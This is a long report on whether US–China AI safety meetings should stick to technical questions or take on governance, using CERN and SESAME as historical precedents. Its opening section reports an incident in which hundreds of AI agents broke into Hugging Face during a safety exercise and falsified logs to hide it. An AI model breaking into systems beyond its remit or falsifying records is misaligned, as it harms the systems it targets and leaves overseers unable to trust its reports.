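# Should AI meetings between rival blocs stay technical or take on governance?

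## What does keeping a cross-bloc AI meeting technical mean?

At cross-bloc AI meetings, scientists, company researchers and officials from the United States, its partners and China discuss the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. A meeting is technical when participants keep to scientific questions, such as how to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon. It takes on governance when they discuss what developers or states must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens if they don't. Hosts and experts disagree about which agenda to offer, partly because the governments whose conduct matters most can walk out if the agenda is too demanding.

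Much of the worry behind these meetings is about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a pandemic, a failure of critical infrastructure, or a loss of human control over AI systems. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists infrastructure hacking, help with bioweapons and out-of-control agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, often online) among the risks that worry both Washington and Beijing. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*. The incident fell far short of a catastrophe, but it gave officials a concrete case of agents attacking a target outside the test, and the next target could be in a rival's territory.

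### The blocs, the host and the tracks

A bloc is a group of states aligned on AI policy, supply chains and security. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two relevant here. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths, and it had 24 signatories by the end of its June 2026 summit. China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Both blocs are loose. Experts at a Brookings dialogue doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer without a public roadmap, and described the Chinese organization as closer to optics than to a set of commitments. The United States and China matter most within these blocs, holding about 75% and 15%, respectively, of the computing power in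 the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

A neutral host is a state or institution that both blocs accept as a convener, whatever its own alignments. Singapore is the main example. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both powers are seeking AI partners in Southeast Asia. The host invites people, shapes the agenda and usually helps draft the final text. A Singapore government agency supplied four of the seven members of the secretariat for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as of Huawei and Alibaba. A neutral host can still take public positions. In September 2026 Singapore signed a declaration calling for control of the most capable AI models, though neither the United States nor China signed it, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a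 US-China duopoly* (2026) points out.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In track one, officials speak for their governments, as in the formal US–China dialogue on AI reported in South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Track two talks involve only private experts, who speak for themselves and hope that officials will take up their ideas. R. David Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has spent seven years in a track two US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Track 1.5 brings officials and private experts together. The Singapore meetings are track 1.5 because people from government safety institutes contribute alongside company researchers, all in an individual capacity. Some writers also use "track two" for talks that include politicians and diplomats, but the narrower meaning is more useful because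 it lets readers know whether anyone present answers to a government.

Whether a meeting is official or unofficial does not determine whether its agenda is technical. Before President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times. That is a fairly technical item for the highest level of official (track one) talks. Private scientists, meanwhile, have taken up governance at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western researchers have proposed red lines that no government had asked them for.

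### A scale of agendas

Seven steps cover most of the range between a purely technical meeting and a treaty negotiation. They are ordered roughly by how much each requires of the parties.

1. Shared facts: the parties agree on what is happening. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from all five UN regions, presented its first report in July 2026.
2. Research priorities: they agree on what scientists should work on next. Researchers from American, Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean institutions planned the first *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of such priorities.
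3. Common test methods: they measure the same thing in the same way. The Singapore and Korean safety institutes jointly tested whether AI agents can complete routine workflows without leaking data.
4. Recommended practices: they advise developers, who remain free to ignore the advice. The 2026 Singapore report comes with ten principles for managing agents, among them giving an agent no more access than its task needs and keeping it interruptible.
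5. Confidence-building measures: they take limited, usually voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without restricting capabilities. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
6. Verification: each party can check that another keeps a commitment. The example here is only a proposal. Signatories of the September declaration want the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model.
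7. Binding red lines: they accept an obligation that some capability, behavior or use of AI must not occur. The nearest case is the understanding that Bessent described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, under which no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

That last example states a red line but has little binding force. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The example also shows that parties can take the steps out of order, since two leaders can announce a prohibition before anyone has agreed how to check it.

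"Verification" has an engineering meaning and a diplomatic one. In engineering, it means checking that a system meets its specification. The Singapore reports use it this way, as the heading of a section on research topics in their chapter on developing trustworthy systems. In diplomacy, it means checking whether a rival government keeps its promises, which scientists could spend two days on engineering verification without discussing. From here on, this report uses the diplomatic meaning unless it says otherwise.

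"Technical" and "governance" are two ends of a scale. Hardly anyone would call a survey of the evidence governance, or a binding ban technical, but people disagree about how to classify what lies between them. Singapore AISI describes the 2026 Consensus as "not a policy document", yet the document's research priorities include practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk in biological security and shared reporting of serious incidents of cyber misuse. Researchers can try to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but experiments can't settle how much help is too much, because that depends on who bears the danger and who bears the burden of precautions. Critics of technical agendas warn that the result here can be depoliticization, which means presenting a contested question as one for experts, so that the political choices in it escape open debate.

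There is a similar argument about the incident channel. *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) calls it crisis communication because the agreement contains no shared standards, reporting thresholds or binding restraints. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Those are governance tasks. The two views are compatible, because a channel that imposes no restraints can still depend on rules that each government has to write and enforce at home.

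Even the lowest step involves a choice about where to stop. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs of the UN panel made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the panel's work as a source of evidence.

### Science diplomacy and its revision

The idea that scientists can keep talking when governments cannot is much older than AI. Science diplomacy is the use of scientific cooperation to serve relations between states, or of diplomacy to serve science. The standard account comes from a joint project of Britain's national academy of science and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In the Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010) they distinguished three kinds:

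- Science in diplomacy informs foreign policy with scientific advice, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
- Diplomacy for science helps scientists cooperate across borders, for instance when governments agree to build ITER, the international fusion reactor.
- Science for diplomacy uses scientific cooperation to improve relations between countries. SESAME, a research facility in Jordan whose founding members include Israel and Iran, is the usual example.

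A cross-bloc AI meeting can be all three kinds of science diplomacy at once. It may produce advice for governments, and it may need governments to grant visas and permissions. But the argument over technical agendas is mostly about science for diplomacy, especially spillover, the claimed effect by which scientific cooperation improves political relations or leads to political agreements. According to the 2010 paper, science offers a "non-ideological environment" for exchange, and cooperation on the scientific side of a sensitive issue can "sometimes" open a route to political dialogue.

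Fifteen years later the same two organizations had lost some of that confidence. The Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025) replaces the three kinds of science diplomacy with two directions of influence, science impacting diplomacy and diplomacy impacting science, partly because people confused the three similar labels and many activities fitted more than one. The revised framework also covers diplomacy that limits science, such as sanctions and research-security rules, and treats science diplomacy as a tool that states and companies use for their own ends, good or bad. The report rejects the assumption that scientific facilities could "somehow rise above geopolitics", citing the end of CERN's cooperation with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It names AI as a case where science is itself a cause of the rivalry, and notes that the United States and China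 left AI out of their renewed science and technology agreement.

The new scheme is also untidy. It puts scientific cooperation that improves relations under science impacting diplomacy, but puts track two talks, and meetings of scientists that strengthen relations, under the opposite heading. Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025), in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?*, object more broadly that the framework oversimplifies the messy realities of power, politics and expertise. For AI meetings, the old label, science for diplomacy, is still more useful, as long as nobody takes the diplomacy for granted.

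### The two positions

Supporters of a narrow agenda assume that rivals will attend only while they give up little by doing so. They therefore look for what Singapore AISI calls an area of mutual interest, safety work that competitors can share with little harm to themselves. The organizers of the 2025 Singapore meeting deliberately left out political questions, as The Decoder (2025) reported. A wider agenda also invites issue linkage, where one side makes agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another. Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026, two days before the leaders were due to gather in Shenzhen, and safety commitments could easily become something to trade for chips. Supporters also assume that repeated work on shared problems builds trust among people who may later advise negotiators. Finally, they argue that later agreements will need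 the measurements that technical meetings produce, because a ban on a dangerous capability does little if nobody can tell whether a model has it.

The opposing position is that the danger comes from incentives and unverified conduct. Companies and states gain by moving fast, each suspects the others of cutting corners, and a list of research priorities changes neither fact. The 2026 Singapore report, which comes from the technical side, supports this view. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If so, part of the problem is that developers do not use what researchers already know. The UN panel also warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it, so waiting for trust to build is risky. People who hold this view can accept that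 technical meetings produce sound science, but they think attending is worth little if the meetings never address who must do what.

Two factual questions underlie the disagreement: whether technical talks ever lead to agreements higher up the scale, and whether governance talks drive rivals away. Events in late 2026 give each camp some support. Washington and Beijing discussed incidents and military use during a dispute over chips, so those subjects do not automatically end a conversation. But they had no neutral host, and they agreed on little. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

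### The main venues in late 2026

The hosts and formats in the table come from Tanner and colleagues, Singapore AISI and, for the US–China talks, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The tracks and the positions on the scale are judgments based on who takes part and what each venue has produced or proposed.

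| Venue | Host | Track | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | Singapore | 1.5 | Research priorities, some recommended practices |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | United Nations | Experts reporting to track one | Shared facts |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations, in Geneva | One, with private groups present | Recommended practices, in general terms |
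| AI for Good Global Summit | International Telecommunication Union and Switzerland | 1.5 | Common test methods |
| World AI Conference and its High-Level Meeting | China, in Shanghai | One, with industry present | Recommended practices |
| US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two governments, without a neutral host | One | Confidence-building measures |

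## What did CERN gain and lose by excluding military work?

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best-known case of governments keeping a scientific venture away from military matters so that more of them could take part. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, nine years after the end of the Second World War, in which many of them had fought each other. From 1960 until the Cold War ended, it also exchanged physicists and equipment with the Soviet Union. Excluding military work made both its founding and the Soviet exchanges easier, but it kept CERN out of the fields that governments cared about most. CERN's managers also spent years limiting what staff could say about politics.

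### What the Convention promised

The founders wrote the exclusion into Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The laboratory's research must be "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", and the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". It must also publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Each of these rules made it politically easier for governments to join.

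Because CERN was restricted to pure research, no government had to share anything it expected to profit from. The historian John Krige explained in Physics Today (2004) that in 1950 people still associated physics with reactors and bombs. A joint laboratory with a reactor would have set national industries against each other, and each government wanted to protect its own nuclear dealings with Washington. An accelerator, which speeds up particles and smashes them into a target, raised fewer of these problems. Accelerators had little or no direct military use, and no European country was willing to pay for the largest one alone, according to *CERN*, an essay by a historian of science in Shells and Pebbles.

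Excluding military work helped West Germany most. After the war the Allies banned applied nuclear physics and reactor construction there, and as late as 1948 the American military government refused German scientists permission for a small accelerator. A civilian laboratory under international control let German physicists return to advanced research without alarming their neighbors. The exclusion also suited Switzerland, the neutral host, and Yugoslavia, the only communist founding member.

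Publishing results gave the members less reason to suspect each other, since a visiting physicist could learn little at CERN that would not appear in a journal. But outsiders got the results too. In 1955 the Soviet official Boris Vannikov complained that the United States would use CERN's work extensively without being a member.

Two less famous provisions also helped. Article III lets a state withhold any information it considers against its security interests to release, so governments could join without risking their nuclear secrets. Article VI bars staff from taking instructions from any government, which made it harder for one member to run the laboratory for its own benefit.

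These rules applied to CERN's own work and did not restrict its members' weapons programs. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) dates Britain's first thermonuclear bomb test to 1957, three years after CERN opened, and nothing in the Convention prohibited the test.

### What the United States wanted from it

A laboratory can avoid military work and still serve a government's foreign policy. With the State Department's approval, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a shared European laboratory at a UNESCO meeting in Florence in June 1950. European physicists later called him the father of CERN, mainly because they learned from his proposal that the United States would not obstruct the project.

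Krige's Physics Today article describes what Washington stood to gain from CERN. American scientists had built radar and the atomic bomb using discoveries made abroad, so a revival of basic research in Europe would help them too. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb a few months earlier, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work, so it was convenient to have Europeans do open research. Membership would also tie West Germany into a European institution, in line with the Marshall Plan. CERN could be a discreet source of intelligence as well. A State Department panel that included Rabi had recommended scientific exchange partly because American scientists could use it to find out how capable their foreign colleagues were.

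Rabi also sincerely wanted to rebuild the European physics in which he had trained, and Krige does not treat the two motives as incompatible. CERN had a powerful sponsor whose interests it served. This matters for today's hosts because rules about pure research would probably not have been enough to protect the project if Washington had wanted it to fail.

Communists objected to the laboratory because of the American interest in it. In 1953 the French communist press attacked the plan as a way of putting European talent at the service of the United States. Geneva's communist party forced a referendum against the laboratory but lost.

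### How physicists worked across the Iron Curtain

CERN's membership never spanned both blocs. Apart from Yugoslavia, its founders were all Western or neutral. When Soviet delegates informally asked about joining in 1955, CERN turned them down, having suspended new admissions for at least two years. East and West cooperated instead through agreements between separate laboratories. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, by Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, reconstructs the history of these agreements from archives in several countries.

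Vannikov advised Moscow to build its own international institute. In March 1956, eleven socialist states agreed to set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, partly in buildings that had belonged to a secret military site. The planners intended from the start to exchange data and staff with CERN, and they thought a powerful accelerator of their own would let them do so from a secure position.

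The exchanges began in 1960, when three physicists from Dubna came to CERN for six months. After a further agreement in 1961, two CERN researchers spent six months at Dubna. Later visitors brought their families and had to know some Russian.

A larger bargain followed at Serpukhov, where the Soviet Union was building an accelerator that reached a world-record 76 GeV (a unit of particle energy) in 1967. CERN's best machine reached 28 GeV. The Soviet physicists wanted better instruments, and CERN wanted access to their beam. Under an agreement signed in Moscow in July 1967, CERN supplied a system for extracting the beam from the accelerator and a device for sorting the particles it produced. Mixed teams built and tested the equipment, and both sides shared data. CERN Courier's *The seeds of East-West collaboration* (1999) credited this agreement with opening the door to wider cooperation between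 East and West.

Western export controls nearly got in the way, because a committee of Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc and CERN's equipment contained 22 commercial components from six countries. European governments gave permission quickly, but the United States refused to release a laser and some similar equipment, so staff at Serpukhov had to find a replacement. Swiss officials interpreted their rules generously and let CERN declare its own shipments. The equipment left Geneva in June 1968, weeks before Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the collaboration continued after the invasion.

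American physicists wanted a similar arrangement but didn't get one until November 1970. Their government insisted on strict reciprocity, with seven scientists going each way, and its security rules were tighter. That year the head of the US National Academy of Sciences tried to arrange a US–Soviet study group on future accelerators without the Europeans. His Soviet counterpart refused because Moscow gained more from having two partners. Today's hosts of AI meetings risk being left out in the same way, since Washington and Beijing already have a dialogue on AI that doesn't depend on a third country.

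The exchange kept scientists in contact through several crises, which is what supporters of technical agendas hope for, but there is little sign here that cooperation in physics led to cooperation in politics. In 1974 CERN's managers put off renewing their Soviet agreement until they knew the outcome of the Helsinki talks on European security, because it would determine how much cooperation their member states would allow. Hof and colleagues call such choices "a barometer of the political climate", which suggests that the exchange followed détente more than it caused it.

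### What neutrality required of the staff

Keeping politics out of CERN took constant effort, which *The Protest that Never Was*, by Hof, Ienna and Turchetti, traces through the laboratory's archives. Under staff regulations adopted in 1955, employees had to avoid any public political activity incompatible with their duties, and they needed the director-general's approval to engage in politics.

In one case, CERN's neutrality meant sparing its host government some embarrassment over apartheid. In 1964, 900 CERN staff signed a petition supporting a UN resolution for the release of political prisoners in South Africa. The director-general, Victor Weisskopf, and the director of administration, George Hampton, forbade its promoter, the physicist Mike Pentz, to publicize it. The next year, Weisskopf vetoed an interview Pentz wanted to give to Swiss television, saying that CERN "must remain neutral".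 Hampton was worried about Switzerland's friendly relations with South Africa, and he assured the South African embassy that the campaign had no official backing.

From 1968, staff only had to inform the director-general about many political activities, but the Vietnam War soon showed how limited that concession was. In 1971, newspapers revealed that a group of American physicists had secretly advised the US Department of Defense on bombing strategy. One of them, the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann, was then a guest at CERN and refused to discuss this work. The managers feared a protest and postponed his June 1972 lectures until January 1973.

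Meanwhile, between a quarter and a third of the staff signed an appeal asking their governments to press Washington to stop the bombing. The managers first required the signatories to say they spoke only for themselves, then wanted all mention of CERN removed. In November a committee of member states' delegates blocked publication, and the appeal never reached the governments it was meant for. The West German delegate cited Article VI, the clause that was supposed to protect staff from pressure by governments.

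The managers believed that open politics would endanger CERN's relations with Switzerland, its member states and its partners in both superpowers. One relationship at stake was the Serpukhov collaboration, which formally opened in June 1972, twelve days before Gell-Mann's first lecture was due. It's hard to know whether the managers were right, because they seldom tested their belief. They gave way in 1971, after 210 employees demanded a lecture on political prisoners in Brazil, and Hof and colleagues record no government reducing its support. An AI meeting that copied these rules could lose more than CERN did, because the researchers who attend are often best placed to warn the public about a dangerous system.

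### Why a fusion laboratory failed

CERN made one early attempt to enter a field closer to national interests. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had researched nuclear fusion in secret, mainly for weapons, and in 1958 they declassified part of the work that might lead to power stations. CERN's directors then proposed a joint study with Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six European states. According to Hof, the proposal met objections at once, with the British physicist Patrick Blackett warning that fusion went beyond basic research and could lead to patent disputes. In June the delegates of states outside Euratom vetoed the plan.

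Britain led Europe in fusion and had the most to lose by sharing. Its delegates accepted a study group only if it did no research of its own, issued no binding recommendations, and limited Euratom to observer status. One of their advisers admitted privately that this could look like "sabotage" of French and Italian hopes. A week after the Council agreed to the group, Britain signed a defense agreement that restored its nuclear collaboration with the United States.

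The fusion study group met three times and advised against a joint laboratory. In 1959 CERN's leaders concluded that the organization should stay out of a field with commercial and strategic significance. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham and chose John Adams, the CERN engineer who had chaired the study group, as its first director.

Adams did keep the group going as an informal network, which held ten meetings by 1964 and drew about 250 people in all. Participants exchanged reports and learned enough about each other's plans to avoid duplicating work. A technical AI meeting offers something close to that now. These governments would accept no more than that, even though most of them were allies.

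There were also obstacles besides national interest. Nobody knew which kind of fusion device would work, so there was no obvious machine to build together, and a second laboratory would have competed with CERN for money and staff. The episode suggests that governments share less as a field comes closer to profit and weapons, but these other obstacles make that effect hard to isolate.

### The break with Russia

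CERN's exchange with the Soviet Union survived the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia and the imprisonment of the Soviet physicist Yuri Orlov, on whose behalf CERN staff campaigned. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led CERN to end its agreement with Moscow. That March, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions, as CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* reported. In June it declared its intention to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse, and in December 2023 it made the decision final. Cooperation was to end on June 27, 2024, for Belarus and November 30, 2024, for Russia (CERN, 2023).

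Fewer than 500 scientists at Russian institutes were still affected by then, according to a CERN spokesman in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion, but that figure includes several hundred from Dubna, which CERN treated separately.

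Dubna's case was different because the institute, known as JINR, is an international organization with its own CERN agreement. That agreement outlasted the one between CERN and the Russian government, which was at war. CERN did cut some ties with JINR in 2022. Each organization lost its observer status at the other, and they canceled their joint conferences (Meduza, *Concerning CERN*, 2024). But the agreement ran until January 2025, and CERN announced only that its Council would review it well before then. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes the cooperation as continuing "under restrictive conditions". In a report on its work in 2025, JINR still counted its computing center as a leader in processing data for one of CERN's main experiments.

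When CERN announced that it intended to end the agreements, it recalled that its founders had wanted to bring nations together for the peaceful pursuit of science. Opponents of the break appeal to the same idea. Altmann and colleagues, physicists and other scholars who argue for keeping contact, point out that CERN had previously excluded a country only once, in 1993, when the UN Security Council required it to drop Serbia and Montenegro. This time the CERN Council acted without such an order. Altmann and colleagues also warn that embittered Russian scientists may turn to military research, but they don't show that this has happened.

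CERN's break with Russia suggests that a technical agenda can give AI meetings only limited protection from political conflict. Russian physicists at CERN were not doing military work, yet most of them lost their places because of a war unrelated to particle physics. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise shut participants out of a meeting on AI safety, however carefully the host had chosen its subjects.

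### Does the template fit AI?

Meetings can follow CERN's rules about scope and publication without owning any equipment. A laboratory modelled on CERN would also need a building, a budget and something expensive that its members want to share. CERN's exchanges with Dubna and Serpukhov are a closer precedent for Singapore's meetings than the laboratory itself, because they connected rival institutions that each kept their own machines.

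The comparison with CERN is weakest on military use. CERN's founders could exclude military work by choosing an accelerator and leaving out the reactor. AI researchers can't separate civilian and military work so easily, since a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Altmann and colleagues note that the European Commission's 2025 rearmament plan includes AI for offensive as well as defensive purposes. A host can still keep weapons programs off the agenda, which may make it easier for rivals to attend. But the meeting would then have as little effect on military AI as CERN had on the hydrogen bomb.

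Commercial secrecy was barely a problem for CERN because the particles it studied weren't commercial products. In AI, private companies own many of the most capable systems, and some of their employees attend the meetings. CERN's members could withhold information for security reasons. An AI version would also have to let companies withhold trade secrets. With both exceptions, participants might end up working mostly on older models or ones their developers have already released.

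CERN's members had a reason to stay because they shared a machine. The United States and China lack that reason because each can build its own machines, even though the United States has far more computing power. They could conceivably make a trade like the one at Serpukhov, with each side offering something the other lacks, such as records of how its own systems have failed. But the Serpukhov trade depended on officials who were relaxed about exporting equipment, and advanced chips are now at the center of the dispute between Washington and Beijing.

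CERN's openness is easier for AI meetings to copy, though only in part. The Singapore meetings already publish their conclusions, but a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would also help someone trying to build one. CERN could promise to publish everything because its results were harmless. An AI meeting would have to decide which results to publish and who may see the rest, which is partly a question of governance.

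Proposals for a "CERN for AI" concern a laboratory, and they vary widely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an international research effort in 2017. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, used the comparison for a plan to fund large computing centers in Europe. Much like the original CERN, her version has neighboring countries pooling money to catch up with the United States, so it would do little to bring Washington and Beijing together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), proposing one international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. CERN never had a monopoly, and no treaty stopped Dubna, Serpukhov and the American laboratories from competing with it. A laboratory with a monopoly would need states to ban such work everywhere else and check compliance,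 so its founders would have to agree on verification and a red line before the scientists could start.

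## What does SESAME show about science between hostile states?

SESAME, outside Amman, is a harder test of science diplomacy than CERN because its members include states hostile to each other, whereas the Soviet Union never joined CERN. SESAME has kept Israel and Iran as members through assassinations, sanctions and open war, but there is little evidence that it has made any government friendlier to another.

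SESAME stands for Synchrotron-light for Experimental Science and Applications in the Middle East. A synchrotron drives electrons around a ring at close to the speed of light, and magnets bend their path, which makes them give off intense light, from infrared to X-rays. Scientists aim this light at samples such as proteins, battery materials or ancient teeth to learn what they contain and how their atoms are arranged. About 60 synchrotrons exist worldwide, and SESAME's is the first in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *Synchotron shines a light in the darkness of the Middle East*.

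### Who joined and who left

The idea for SESAME came partly from a conversation in CERN's cafeteria, where the physicists Sergio Fubini, an Italian, and Eliezer Rabinovici, an Israeli, wondered whether the CERN model could work in the Middle East (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, *SESAME*, 2025). In 1995 Egyptian and Israeli officials met at the Red Sea resort of Dahab and endorsed Arab–Israeli cooperation in science. Germany then offered parts of a Berlin synchrotron that it was about to retire, and Jordan beat five other countries in the region to become the host. Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, suggested putting the laboratory under UNESCO because CERN had started that way (CERN Courier, 2003). SESAME legally came into being in 2004 and opened in May 2017.

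In 2002 SESAME had 13 members, according to Physics Today's *Synchrotron partners take steps to open SESAME*. Bahrain, Greece, Morocco, Oman and the United Arab Emirates have since left, though Greece and the Emirates still attend as observers. In May 2026 the remaining eight were Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Türkiye, according to the European synchrotron laboratory ESRF (2026). Israel and Iran both stayed despite their hostility, while several states less involved in the region's conflicts left. The new Statutes required members to pay dues, which may explain some of the departures. Lausi and colleagues note that Pakistan is also inclined to leave.

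SESAME is also looking for new members. Germany announced in November 2025 that it would become an associate member (Petra, *Germany to join Jordan's SESAME as associate member*, 2025). SESAME called Germany its first associate member, although CERN Courier had earlier reported that Iraq would become one. Iraq apparently never completed the process.

### How enemies share a council

SESAME's Statutes, whose English text appears in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *中東における実験科学及び応用のための放射光国際センター(SESAME)規定*, let each member send two delegates to the Council and cast one vote, so Palestine's vote counts as much as Israel's. UNESCO also has a vote, but observers, including the United States, China and Russia, do not. The budget, the scientific program and the choice of director all need a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block them.

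SESAME's members jointly fund its yearly budget. A member loses its vote if its arrears exceed its dues for the current year, and one that pays nothing for four years counts as having resigned. The Council can waive both penalties when the cause is beyond the member's control, so it can keep a country as a member when sanctions or war prevent it from paying.

Expelling a member from SESAME is very difficult. All the others must agree, and the only ground is a breach of the Statutes, so the Council can't punish a government for starting a war. CERN's member states cut ties with Russia, which wasn't a member, but the hostile states at SESAME are all members, and it's hard to imagine the other seven members uniting against either Israel or Iran.

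Much like CERN's Convention, the Statutes rule out secret research and require publication. They don't forbid any topic of conversation, but the Council's formal business is the laboratory's program, money and staff, so delegates have no reason to debate borders or uranium enrichment. "We are talking one neutral language, we are talking science," the director, Khaled Toukan, told The Irish Times.

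Scientists compete for time on the machine by submitting proposals twice a year. International experts in four fields review the proposals and generally accept 50–60% of them. The exception is a beamline (a station where the light reaches the samples) paid for by Türkiye, where part of the time will be reserved for Turkish users. Over eight years SESAME received 1,038 proposals from 45 countries, and research done there had led to 133 publications by March 2025, according to Lausi and colleagues.

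According to IYBSSD2022's *The first synchrotron light source in the Middle East and neighbouring countries*, visitors typically stay a week or two, two or three times a year, and analyze their data at home. Israeli and Iranian teams can therefore both use SESAME without working together. That probably helps the laboratory survive, but it also limits the contact that is supposed to build trust. Joint experiments do happen. *Non-destructive study of ancient glass and other vitreous materials from Southwest Asia* describes one with users from Italy, Jordan, Palestine, Switzerland and Türkiye, a mix that avoids the most difficult pairings.

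Money has often been a bigger problem than politics. Physics Today's *Progress and problems with Middle East light source* reported that, during construction, Schopper expected the members' annual budget to rise from about $1 million to $4.5 million once the machine started up. By 2018, members and outside donors had invested around $100 million in total, according to a report by The World in which a SESAME scientist called money the biggest challenge.

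### What conflict stopped

Ordinary border controls caused some of the trouble. In 2006, 35 Iranian scientists missed a meeting of prospective users in Alexandria because they could not get Egyptian visas. Physics Today's *Iranians Fume Over a Closed SESAME* (2006) reported that the project had increased tension between the two countries. Iran nevertheless stayed in the project.

Iran has also not paid money it promised. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each pledged $5 million toward construction, on top of their dues. Lausi and colleagues write that Iran "has not yet been able to fulfill its promise", but they don't give a reason. Sanctions are a likely reason, because Iran blamed them when it fell $16.3 million behind on its UN dues, as Reinl reported in *US sanctions cost Iran its vote in UN assembly*. The missing $5 million did not stop construction, and Iran kept its membership.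 The joint pledge had encouraged the European Union to provide €5 million for magnets and Italy €1 million for other equipment.

By the time of the 2012 pledge, assassins had killed two members of Iran's delegation to SESAME, according to Physics Today's *SESAME participants put politics aside to fund synchrotron* (2012), yet Iran still joined Israel in the funding deal. Israel later targeted more than a dozen of Iran's leading nuclear professors and scholars in June 2025 and killed more scientists in the war that began in February 2026, as Salem and Shalev (2026) reported in *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe*. They don't say that any of these victims had worked with SESAME.

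Israel and Palestine both remained members during the Gaza war, but membership does not guarantee that scientists can do research. Scientists who signed a petition quoted by Dawn said the war was compromising collaboration between Israelis and Palestinians, though they were writing about CERN. Khairieh Rassas, a vice president of An-Najah National University in the West Bank, told a symposium at SESAME in October 2026 that researchers in conflict zones have the ability and ambition to do science but lack the conditions and resources, according to Wattan News Agency's *من مركز SESAME*.

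The war with Iran reached Jordan, SESAME's host country, which in March 2026 came under its first significant attacks since 1967, as Oweis (2026) reported in *Postcard from Amman*. Iranian missiles and drones were still striking at bases there in August and had by then killed three American soldiers, according to The National's *What missiles?* (2026). In Iran, authorities counted more than 30 universities hit by US and Israeli strikes, and many regions suspended in-person teaching, according to *Iran war hits centres of hope halts science research*. Iranian scientists also faced internet shutdowns and visa barriers, according to Marburg University's *New letter in Science* (2026). Many of them must have been unable to travel to Jordan.

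Research at SESAME was continuing "albeit with adjustments", according to Intelligence Online's *Amman speeds up plans to upgrade F-16 fleet amid regional tensions* (2026), which did not specify the adjustments. SESAME's Council held its 48th meeting in May at ESRF in Grenoble, France. ESRF listed both Iran and Israel as members but did not say which delegations came, so its account does not show whether Iranians and Israelis were in the same room.

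### Has cooperation spilled over into politics?

People who call SESAME a diplomatic success may mean that the channel has survived, that scientists have changed their attitudes, or that governments have changed their policies. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as if it supported the others.

The best-supported claim about SESAME is that it has survived conflict between its members. Its Council still meets, the synchrotron still runs, and no member has walked out over a war. The main doubt is how much its survival required of anyone, since Iran could remain a member without paying its $5 million and scientists from hostile countries could avoid each other.

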